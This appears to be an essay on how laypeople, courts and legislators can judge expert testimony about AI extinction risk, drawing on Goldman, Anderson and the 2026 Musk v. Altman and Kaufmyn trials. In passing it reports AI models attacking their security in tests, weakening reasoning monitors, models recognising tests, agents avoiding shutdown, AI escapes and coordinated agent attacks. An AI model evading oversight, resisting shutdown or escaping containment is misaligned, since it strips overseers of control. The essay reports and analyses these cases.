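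Nearly everyone who testifies about AI risk has some personal stake in it. Developers' employees have salaries and careers to protect, and academics need grants and a reputation. The staff of a safety charity may depend on donors who are worried about AI. A former employee who has publicly broken with a company may want to show that leaving was right. Some witnesses also believed in rapid technological progress, or in strict regulation, long before they studied the question. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect than one person's financial interest, because the colleagues a listener would consult have it too. His example is researchers who habitually overstate their findings to attract funding.

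If almost no witness is disinterested, it helps to ask what each would have said if the facts had been different. If a company spokesman would call a product safe whether or not it was, his assurance leaves the odds unchanged, as does the testimony of the experts who repeat a paper. Pachocki's disclosure that OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning is becoming less dependable deserves more weight, because the company had little to gain from it. A company may benefit from warnings that make its products sound powerful, but admitting that a particular safeguard is weakening is less useful as advertising than a general warning about the power of AI.

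### Track records

Goldman suggests that an expert's past success may be the best evidence available to a novice. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only an astronomer can assess it, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and check. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't, and a novice can recognise that without learning any astronomy.

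Experts can't build a track record of this sort by forecasting human extinction. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. The two invented experts from earlier put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% and 0.2%, which makes survival 90% and 99.8% likely. Survival would barely favour the sceptic, because both experts thought it likely.

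Forecasts about nearer events are more useful. A common way to score them is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Kokotajlo's guess of about 50% that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 will score about 0.25 whatever happens. That score alone can't show whether he is a good forecaster, so a listener would need to see many of his predictions.

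A good record on near-term questions also may not predict accuracy on other questions. If the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert has underestimated recent progress, that is a reason to distrust the same expert's date for AGI, but it is little evidence of whether safeguards will hold or people could contain a failure. Superforecasters earned their reputation on other kinds of question. A sceptic may take that record as a sign of good general judgement, while an expert alarmed about AI may think those questions were easier.

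Goldman concedes that a juror has no opportunity to look up the witnesses' track records. A committee that plans a hearing months ahead has time to do this, and could ask every witness for a list of past predictions with their dates.

### Anderson's public signs of trustworthiness

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman. She argues that citizens mostly decide what to believe about science by deciding whom to believe, and that a secondary education and an internet connection are enough to do that well. They have to assess whether a witness is competent, honest and responsive to criticism.

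Anderson ranks people by competence, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to researchers who publish regularly on the subject and the leaders of the field. Signs of dishonesty include selective use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. A witness who refuses without good reason to share data, or who goes to the press before making a case to other experts, is avoiding criticism. A witness also avoids criticism by repeating a claim that has been publicly refuted without answering the refutation, which Anderson calls dialogic irrationality. In her example, someone denies that there are any fossils of creatures in transition between species. A palaeontologist lists a series that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier simply repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier has not answered the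 palaeontologist.

Anderson applies her criteria to climate change, using only a simple web search. She quickly finds a survey of published papers in which none rejected human-caused warming, and another in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly. She also checks a petition that claimed 31,072 signatures against the consensus. Only about 1,400 of the signatories claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject, and when *Scientific American* looked at 30 of these, it found one active researcher.

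A dishonest but well-prepared witness can pass some of these tests. Anderson imagines the denier replying that two of the creatures in the whale series were reptiles. That would be false, but it would look like an answer, and only someone who knew about fossils would catch it. Her tests therefore work better for ruling witnesses out than for choosing among those who remain. Ruling some out is still useful when anyone with a strong opinion about AI can find an audience.

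Anderson herself raises a harder objection, that people who can judge trustworthiness often don't. She describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate experts. When an expert called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was trustworthy and knowledgeable, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same expert called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%. Anderson also blames misleading news reports and the tendency of Americans to live and talk among people who agree with them. She responds that democracies should change how citizens discuss politics rather than give up on citizens' judgement. A citizen forum can address some of these problems by bringing together people who disagree and giving them the same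 evidence, but their values can still affect which experts they trust.

Climate change is also an easier case than AI, because climate scientists largely agree and much of their evidence is public. AI developers keep many results private, sometimes for a good reason such as security, so a refusal to share data is hard to interpret. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus. By her account, then, a legislator could use public signs of trustworthiness to exclude unreliable witnesses, but not to decide what to believe about extinction.

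### Deference and arbitrary choices

Hardwig thinks it is often irrational for laypeople to think for themselves. A layman's belief is rational if he has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, even if he could never understand those reasons. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. A layman may raise objections, but only experts can tell whether an objection matters, so he has to let them overrule him even when the objection still seems good to him.

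Hardwig allows an important exception for a layman who has grounds to think that an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He says such accusations matter more coming from laymen than from other scientists, because scientists can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. When a developer keeps its evidence secret, outside scientists can't test its arguments either, so they have to rely on the same signs as everyone else.

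Goldman replies that trust in experts need not be as blind as Hardwig makes it sound. A novice may lack the reasons behind two experts' views and still have her own reasons to think one of them is better informed, such as a long record of correct predictions. Hardwig also acknowledges that his advice doesn't settle whom to defer to when experts disagree. He says that a rational layman must then suspend belief or, if he can't, form a belief on an admittedly non-rational basis.

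Scott Brewer (1998), in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, doubts that courts can do any better. He imagines a jury of twelve non-mathematicians deciding between two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles has proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody would trust the verdict, yet Brewer thinks courts do something disturbingly similar when jurors choose between scientists. Because jurors don't understand the aims and methods of science, they rely on credentials, reputation and demeanour. Brewer calls such a choice epistemically arbitrary, meaning that the jurors have no adequate reason to think they have picked the expert who is right. He argues that a verdict based on such a choice is often legally unjustified too.

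Gustavo Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, answers that Brewer and his critics have been looking for a single criterion that settles every conflict between experts. Ribeiro argues that none exists, because what makes testimony reliable varies from case to case, but that a criterion can still settle some conflicts. Brewer's example is also unusually hard for jurors, since nearly everything in dispute about a proof is esoteric. A dispute about AI risk includes claims about company incentives, foreign governments and whether anyone ran a particular test. A jury's verdict on whether a training method prevents deception would be as worthless as its verdict on Fermat, but its finding that nobody had tested the method would still have value.

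Another response is to change the question jurors are asked. Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, agrees that laypeople can't decide expert questions and wants a rule that points them to the expert community. Robert Evans, a social scientist at Cardiff University, explains that jurors would decide whether the relevant experts believe that X causes Y, rather than whether it does. According to Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, Cheng argues that judges and juries would find this easier than choosing between experts.

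Experts don't agree on the probability of extinction, but they do agree on some narrower points. For example, most of Field's respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A non-specialist can reasonably rely on this kind of agreement, as long as she doesn't treat it as agreement about how large the risk is.

Suspending belief also doesn't relieve a legislator of the decision, because leaving the law as it is has consequences too. She can act without deciding which expert is right. Suppose she will not accept more than a 1% chance of extinction and has heard only the two invented experts, who estimate it at 10% and 0.2%. If she averages the estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right, the result exceeds 1% once she gives the higher estimate slightly more than an 8% chance. She could therefore think the alarmed expert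 is very probably wrong and still vote for restrictions, if she believed they would work.

A weakness of this method is that a witness can gain influence by naming a bigger number. If the alarmed expert had said 100%, a trust of less than one in a hundred would have been enough to push the average past 1%. So the legislator still has to test her witnesses and ask how each arrived at the figure before she averages their estimates.

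### What a non-specialist can and cannot judge

A careful listener without technical training can judge several things well:

- Whether a witness answered the question. "I don't know" may be an honest answer, but it is easy to tell apart from an estimate.
- Whether a witness's statements fit together. A council member in New York needed no knowledge of machine learning to ask how OpenAI could go on training models if, as Dwyer said, even a 1% risk was unacceptable and she didn't know the real figure.
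- Whether a witness has a conflict of interest, provided that the organisers require witnesses to disclose who pays them.
- Whether anyone has tested a claim, and who. Anyone can understand METR and Redwood's statement that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes, without knowing how the fixes work.
- How much risk is worth taking, for what benefit, and who should bear it.

She can judge other matters with help, preferably from an adviser whom neither side chose:

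- Whether a study supports the conclusion a witness draws from it. With OpenAI's comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an adviser could explain why it matters how many tests there were, and whether Astra might have recognised the setting as a test.
- Whether the steps of a forecast make sense. Most people can follow a multiplication, but they may need someone to point out that a step is missing, or that an expert has counted the same doubt twice.

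A non-specialist can hardly judge whether a technical safety method works, for example whether training that makes a model behave well in tests will keep it under control once it is more capable. Specialists don't have a satisfactory theory of this either. But she can ask how many experts outside the company behind the method have examined it, what result would persuade its inventors that it had failed, and what the company would do then.

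## Expert testimony on AI risk in court

In the first half of 2026, Stuart Russell testified about AI to two juries in the San Francisco Bay Area. Elon Musk's lawyers called him in a lawsuit against OpenAI, and the defence called him in the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn, a protester who had blocked the company's front door. The first jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the second had to decide whether Kaufmyn's fears excused breaking the law, so neither had to decide how dangerous AI is.

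### How expert evidence reaches a jury

In an American trial the parties supply the evidence, so each looks for and pays experts whose opinions help its case. Musk's lawyers paid Russell $5,000 an hour, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Both sides also hired other academics. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported that OpenAI hired two law professors and a professor of social policy to testify about non-profit organisations and how they deal with businesses.

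Before a federal civil trial, each hired expert must give the other side a written report listing their opinions and reasons, their pay, their publications from the past ten years and the cases in which they testified in the past four years. The other side can then question the expert under oath in a deposition. Lawyers therefore get much of the information about interests and past work that Goldman thinks a novice should look for, and they can present it to the jury.

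The judge decides which expert opinions the jury may hear. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a witness with relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side that calls the witness must also show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact in issue;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
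- the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The words "more likely than not" were added to the rule in December 2023. Some judges had admitted weak opinions on the theory that jurors could discount them, and the drafters wanted judges to settle these points themselves. The drafters also reworded the last condition to keep experts from claiming more than their method supports.

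Judges assessing reliability start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a Supreme Court case about whether an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects. The Court listed five factors that a judge may consider. The table applies them to a forecast of extinction and to OpenAI's test result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| *Daubert* factor | "AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100" | "This model tried to attack the security around it in 56% of tests" |
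|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test the claim, and has anyone done so? | Not as a whole, though people can test some of the steps behind it | Yes, by running the tests again |
| Have other specialists reviewed it in print? | They have published surveys and arguments, but few derivations of a number | Only if the company publishes its method |
| What is the error rate? | Unknown | Statisticians can estimate it from the number of tests |
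| Do standards govern the method? | No, each expert weighs the considerations personally | Yes, if the testers fixed a procedure beforehand |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | No, their estimates run from 0% to almost 100% | Probably as a measurement, less so as a guide to real use |

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to experts who are not scientists, such as engineers, and let judges choose the factors that suit the testimony. Long experience in a field can therefore be enough to support some expert opinions.

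Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude even reliable testimony if a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Musk tried to use this rule against the three academics OpenAI had hired, arguing that they would repeat one another. The judge refused because each side had limited time and could use it as it liked.

After an expert testifies, the opposing lawyer cross-examines them, usually with narrow questions about pay, gaps in the research and inconsistent statements the expert has made elsewhere. The judge later instructs the jury on the law. Under the standard instruction in California's federal courts, jurors may accept or reject an expert's opinion and give it whatever weight they think it deserves, considering the expert's qualifications and reasons and the other evidence. Jurors usually announce a verdict without explaining it,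 so outsiders can rarely tell which expert they believed.

### Relevance and public importance

All evidence must also be relevant. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact more or less probable and that fact matters to the legal claim. To identify which facts matter, lawyers break a claim into its elements, the separate things a party has to prove. If a company sues a supplier over late computer chips, the elements concern the contract, the delivery and the loss. Testimony that the chips may go into a system that endangers everyone alive wouldn't help the jury decide whether they arrived late.

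There are good reasons for this rule. A defendant needs to know beforehand which accusations to answer, and jurors should not punish a company for a danger that nobody has sued it over. The court also has no power to set AI policy for people who are not parties to the case. But the rule means that nobody has a right to have a jury answer a question just because it matters to the public. Someone who wants a court to examine AI risk has to find a legal claim that depends on it.

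### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed its charitable mission in order to make money. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. The claims had some connection to AI risk because the founders had said they wanted to develop AGI safely for everyone's benefit.

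OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell. In its motion, it called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a campaign group critical of OpenAI, responded that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. This is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it doesn't answer the legal objection, because even if Altman believes the danger is real, his lawyers can still argue that a particular witness has no reliable way to measure it.

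PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell's deposition of 2 December 2025, in which he was asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk. He replied "that's the right question" and called it very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He didn't know how the economist Daron Acemoglu had arrived at 25%, except as a best guess.

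Russell's own argument needed less precision. He thought humanity would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year, and he saw no reason to believe the real risk was anywhere near that low. A risk of 1% per year would be a million times his limit, so he didn't need to know whether the true figure was 1% or 25%. But his limit is a claim about how much risk people will accept, and a computer scientist has no special authority on that question.

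At a hearing on 13 March 2026, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had put the risk at 1% to 3% per year for ten years without scientific basis. That is roughly a 10% to 26% chance over the decade. The lawyer added that jurors might worry about themselves and their families. According to Local News Matters, Musk's lawyers replied that they had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that a risk existed.

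In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled separately on each of Russell's four opinions.

| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Allowed | It related directly to Musk's theory of the case |
| Without progress in understanding and controlling it, AI presents substantial risks | Allowed | It could help jurors decide whether OpenAI broke its charitable commitments by pursuing profit |
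| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Allowed | Russell had long experience and cited evidence of huge private investment |
| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Excluded | It relied on other people's probabilities, which Russell did not adopt as his own |

The last ruling relied partly on the rule against hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts distrust hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. Experts may use colleagues' work to form an opinion, but Russell would only have been passing on the probabilities. The judge also found under Rule 403 that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported figures, the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value.

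The judge was more receptive to another uncertain number, an estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk's contributions. She wrote that the test was whether his method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts, not whether she agreed with him, and she found that he had adequately explained the estimate. Wazzan had worked out the figure himself from stated inputs, such as Musk's share of the early funding, and OpenAI's lawyers could question him about each one, though the result may be no more accurate than the estimates of extinction risk. An AI expert who wants a jury to hear a probability would do better to derive it in steps that can each be defended.

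The ruling is easier to defend for the probabilities than for the rest of the fourth opinion. Russell's wording of the opinion contained no number, so the judge could have barred the figures and still let him testify that neglected risks might become catastrophic. OpenAI could reply that telling jurors a defendant's product might kill them could frighten them even without a percentage.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried to reopen the question on 30 April, before the jurors came in. He said it was ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from them, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers answered, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She said a federal court might hold such a trial one day, and added that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks.

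Jurors still heard about extinction when Musk told them on his first day of testimony that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). Parties may explain their motives, and Musk's fear of AI was part of his account of why he helped start OpenAI, so he didn't have to show that he had a reliable method. As a result, the most extreme claim came from a man with a competing AI company, and the judge had barred the professor who could have explained the claim's weaknesses.

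Russell testified on 4 May. He told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, false information and chatbot users who become psychotic, and he said that whichever company first developed AGI would gain a growing lead over the rest. He also described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). But he was not there to assess OpenAI's safety policies, and eWeek judged that cross-examination had narrowed the legal relevance of his testimony. Jurors could accept that the whole industry was under pressure to cut corners without knowing whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

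The testimony lasted 11 days, according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* (2026). The nine jurors then took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the legal deadline, because he knew of the conduct he complained about more than three years before he sued. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* notes that they therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory jury's finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims. Musk's side announced an appeal. The verdict settled nothing about AI risk, and Russell's evidence probably did not affect it, since nothing he said about AI could show when Musk learned what OpenAI was doing.

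### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

AI risk was much more relevant to Kaufmyn's trial, because her defence depended on it. She is a retired teacher and an organiser of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent international ban on developing AI. On Saturday 22 February 2025, its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police officers told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but the protesters refused. This account comes from the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*.

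Kaufmyn planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses an offence committed to prevent a greater harm. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, subpoenaed Altman, apparently to make him testify about existential risk. Kaufmyn had cited his remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". The court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, and the defence hoped to reissue it, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. A warning from Altman would have been harder to dismiss as biased than one from an activist, but it would have helped with only part of the defence.

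California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM No. 3403, has six elements. The defendant must prove that each is more likely true than not.

| What the defendant must prove | Is it a factual claim about AI? |
|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | Partly. Experts can testify about how severe the danger is and how soon it might arrive, but jurors decide whether that makes it an emergency |
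| She had no adequate legal alternative | No. It concerns what protest, lobbying, lawsuits and elections could achieve |
| Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided | Partly. Jurors have to compare the danger from AI with the danger from a chained door |
| She actually believed that her act was necessary | No. It concerns her state of mind |
| A reasonable person would have believed so too | Partly. Expert warnings can make the fear reasonable without making the blockade a reasonable response |
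| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Hardly. Nobody suggests that she built the systems she feared |

Russell could help with the first element and some of the third and fifth. A much bigger problem for Kaufmyn was that she had lawful alternatives. The police had offered her one on the spot, and she could also campaign for a new law. After the verdict, she told reporters that Stop AI was turning to City Hall because legislators were the ones who needed to stop the companies. It is also hard to see how blocking one door on a Saturday could have prevented an AI catastrophe.

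Protesters have run into this difficulty before. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court heard the case of people who had disrupted a tax office to protest American policy in El Salvador. It ruled out the necessity defence for indirect civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law other than the one they object to. The court reasoned that they could always appeal to Congress, and that their offence was unlikely to end the harm. Californian state courts don't have to follow that decision, but its reasoning closely fits Kaufmyn's blockade. Her supporters could answer that legislators move slowly and that a law passed after AI escapes control would be useless. To accept that, jurors would need to believe a particular forecast of AI progress and that a blockade would help.

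It is only partly clear how Judge Michael Begert handled the necessity defence. A Californian judge lets jurors consider necessity only if there is substantial evidence for it, and many protesters' defences never reach the jury. NDTV quoted David Krueger, the founder of Evitable, as saying afterwards that the jury had rejected Kaufmyn's necessity defence. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) also reported that fear of AI had not persuaded the jurors to excuse an offence. Both accounts imply that Begert let the jurors consider necessity. But the prosecutor's statement, the reports in Gazetteer SF and CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* do not give his instructions or his reasons. They also do not record what Russell told the jury, so it is unknown whether he could discuss extinction more freely than in Oakland.

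The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Mishaan said Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment concerns. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

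Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", given Russell's testimony. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins called it a "resounding message" against protesters who endanger the public. Both inferred a lot from the verdict, since the jurors gave no reasons for it. The jurors could have believed everything Russell said and still convicted Kaufmyn if they thought she had a lawful alternative.

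### The collider cases

If the necessity defence only compared harms, it would excuse anyone with a sufficiently frightening theory, because almost any offence seems minor compared with human extinction. A federal court in Hawaii faced a similar problem in a 2008 civil case, when Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked it to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared that the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

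No court decided whether they were right. The judge in Hawaii dismissed the case because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the collider and did not control it, so an American environmental law did not apply. In 2010 an appeals court held that Wagner's fear was too speculative to give him standing, the right to bring a claim. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint that year, holding that even someone who alleges the destruction of the Earth has to explain coherently how it would happen.

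Simple cost-benefit reasoning would not have solved the problem. Judge Learned Hand proposed a famous test for negligence, under which someone should take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose the probability is Russell's 1 in 100 million per year. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 lives a year, which would justify a substantial precaution but probably not a ban on a whole field of research. If the loss includes every future generation, the formula can justify almost any precaution. The result then depends mostly on the size of the loss the plaintiff claims and on a tiny probability, which a judge can't check.

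Eric Johnson, a law professor, proposed a way around this in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). A judge who can't assess the physics can still examine the people who vouch for it. She can ask whether they would lose money or status if the project stopped, whether their institution's culture encourages people to raise doubts, and how often they or others in a similar position have made mistakes. Judges already examine motives and institutions in fraud and discrimination cases.

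Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why the chance of a mistake matters so much. The total risk is:

(chance the safety argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the risk they calculated. A judge can use evidence about the physicists' interests, culture and past errors to help estimate how likely such a flaw is, but not how large the risk would be if there were one.

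The arguments for the collider's safety changed over the years. Physicists first thought that such machines had far too little energy to make black holes. When new theories suggested that the collider might make them, physicists answered that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. In 2008 they added an argument that did not depend on evaporation: cosmic rays have struck dense stars at higher energies for billions of years, and the stars are still there. A sceptical judge could see these changes as a sign of overconfidence, but physicists also took objections seriously and produced a stronger argument.

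The main weakness of Johnson's method is that people with strong interests can still be right. Nearly everyone who understood the collider well had some connection with particle physics. The collider has since run for years without harming the Earth, so a judge who stopped it because of its experts' interests would have delayed valuable research for no benefit. She would also have needed to examine the plaintiffs' experts just as closely, and judges have no special training in assessing a laboratory's culture.

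The method suits AI better than the collider in some respects. Brockman revealed during Musk's trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and courts can examine the escapes of 2026 as a recent record of failed containment. AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence for the collider's safety, since no machine more capable than people has ever occurred in nature. But physicists largely agreed that the collider was safe, whereas AI experts disagree with one another. A judge who discounts the developers' testimony because they own shares still has to decide how far to trust their critics, who have interests of their own.

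### Better ways to hear the evidence

Reforms to expert evidence would not have changed the result in Musk's case, which was decided on a deadline, and probably would not have changed it in Kaufmyn's. They would matter in the kind of trial Gonzalez Rogers imagined, where a claim depended on how dangerous an AI system was.

Federal judges can already appoint an expert under Rule 706, and both sides may cross-examine that expert. In the 1990s, when thousands of women claimed that silicone breast implants had made them ill, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists. After about two years, they reported that the research did not support a link with the immune and connective tissue diseases at issue. A court-appointed expert works for neither side and can tell jurors where the two sides' experts agree. Yet in a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, about four in five federal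 judges said they had never used one.

In AI cases, the difficulty is deciding whom to appoint. If the judge chose Russell, OpenAI would object, and the other side would object equally to a scientist who trusts current safeguards. Jurors might also defer to the court's expert, so the judge's choice would in effect decide the dispute. Court-appointed experts are more promising for narrow questions, such as whether a developer's logs show that an agent tried to avoid shutdown. A panel with members from both camps could report on broader questions if it also set out its disagreements. A science court would go further and give the factual dispute to a separate body.

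Another proposal is to choose jurors who understand the subject. Brewer argues that whoever decides a scientific dispute should have both enough scientific training to judge the evidence and the legal authority to give a verdict. English courts once used special juries of merchants in commercial cases, and until the 1960s New York had "blue ribbon" juries, chosen from a list of people thought especially well qualified. Jurors with technical training could notice that a safety test was too small, or that a witness had avoided a question. They would also have less need to rely on how confident a witness seems, although experiments with mock jurors are a better way to find out how much ordinary jurors do this.

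But federal law requires courts to draw juries at random from a fair cross-section of the community, so Congress would have to change the law. People who understand AI are also likely to work in the industry, own shares in it or have taken a side in the debate. Lawyers would try to remove all of them, which might leave few candidates. Jurors also decide more than technical questions. In a case like Kaufmyn's, they judge what a reasonable person would do, and engineers have no better claim to answer that than people from other walks of life. As a compromise, a specialist panel could answer a few written technical questions and leave the verdict to an ordinary jury.

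Educating judges would be cheaper. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies publish a *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* for them, and its fourth edition (2025) contains a guide to artificial intelligence. A judge who understands the basics can better distinguish a measured result from a personal forecast and admit one without the other. This needs no change in the law, and it helps in every AI case she hears. But it does less for jurors, who still hear only the parties' experts. A guide can also become controversial. In February 2026 the Center withdrew the manual's chapter on climate science after Republican state attorneys general complained that it was biased. The AI guide also predates the attack on Hugging Face, so a judge in a trial about that attack would still need witnesses to explain how hundreds of AI agents came to act together.

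## Legislative hearings on AI risk

Judge Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that their case was not a trial on the safety risks of AI. Legislators can hold hearings on those risks without waiting for a lawsuit that depends on them. They may do this to prepare laws, check on the government or draw attention to a problem. Members of the US Senate, the Australian parliament and the New York City Council all held such hearings in the autumn of 2026.

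### How a hearing works

In the US Congress, the chair of a committee picks the subject and invites most of the witnesses. Members of the minority party can insist on calling their own witnesses on at least one day. Each witness submits a written statement, summarises it aloud and then answers questions. Members of a House committee get five minutes each for questions and answers. A committee can let a few members or its staff question a witness for longer, within limits, if it divides the time equally between the parties.

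A committee may put witnesses under oath, but knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a crime even when the witness is not under oath. Most witnesses testify voluntarily. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena and try to have it enforced.

After a hearing, members often send witnesses further questions in writing. Witnesses can also correct what they said. For example, the Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* page lists a clarification that one witness sent 17 days after a hearing in September 2025. Australian committees also publish transcripts, so outsiders can check a witness's claims later (Parliament of Australia, *Public Hearings*).

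Legislative hearings differ from trials mainly in who tests the evidence and what happens at the end. No judge screens testimony for reliability, so Kokotajlo could give senators his personal guess of 50% about the automation of AI research, which a trial judge might well have excluded. Nor is there an opposing lawyer who has read the witness's earlier statements and can spend an hour asking about inconsistencies. Legislators can also take no action after hearing the testimony, whereas jurors are expected to return a verdict.

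### Washington in 2023

In May 2023, at one of Congress's first prominent hearings on the new chatbots, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models. Two of the subcommittee's members, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that September with a licensing system run by an independent body. Congress did not adopt it. In 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

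Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried another format, holding nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, mostly behind closed doors. Senators listened to company heads, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights advocates. The resulting roadmap, published in May 2024, called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most of the law-making to the ordinary committees.

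### Two sessions in New York

On 23 September 2026, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Hugging Face's Clem Delangue and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the United Nations Security Council. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Amodei asked for common standards for testing models, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

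The Security Council is not a legislature, and its meetings usually consist of speeches by the guests and then by the members. That format left little chance to ask Altman which decisions OpenAI would hand over. Delangue argued for open-source AI, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026), and a questioner might have asked him how anyone could withdraw an open model that turned out to be dangerous.

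The governments still disagreed after the speeches. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator, while China's ambassador wanted stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Anthropic had made a similar appeal at the Council's first meeting on AI, where its co-founder Jack Clark said big technology companies could not be trusted to guarantee safety and asked for work on ways to test AI systems, according to Lederer's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023).

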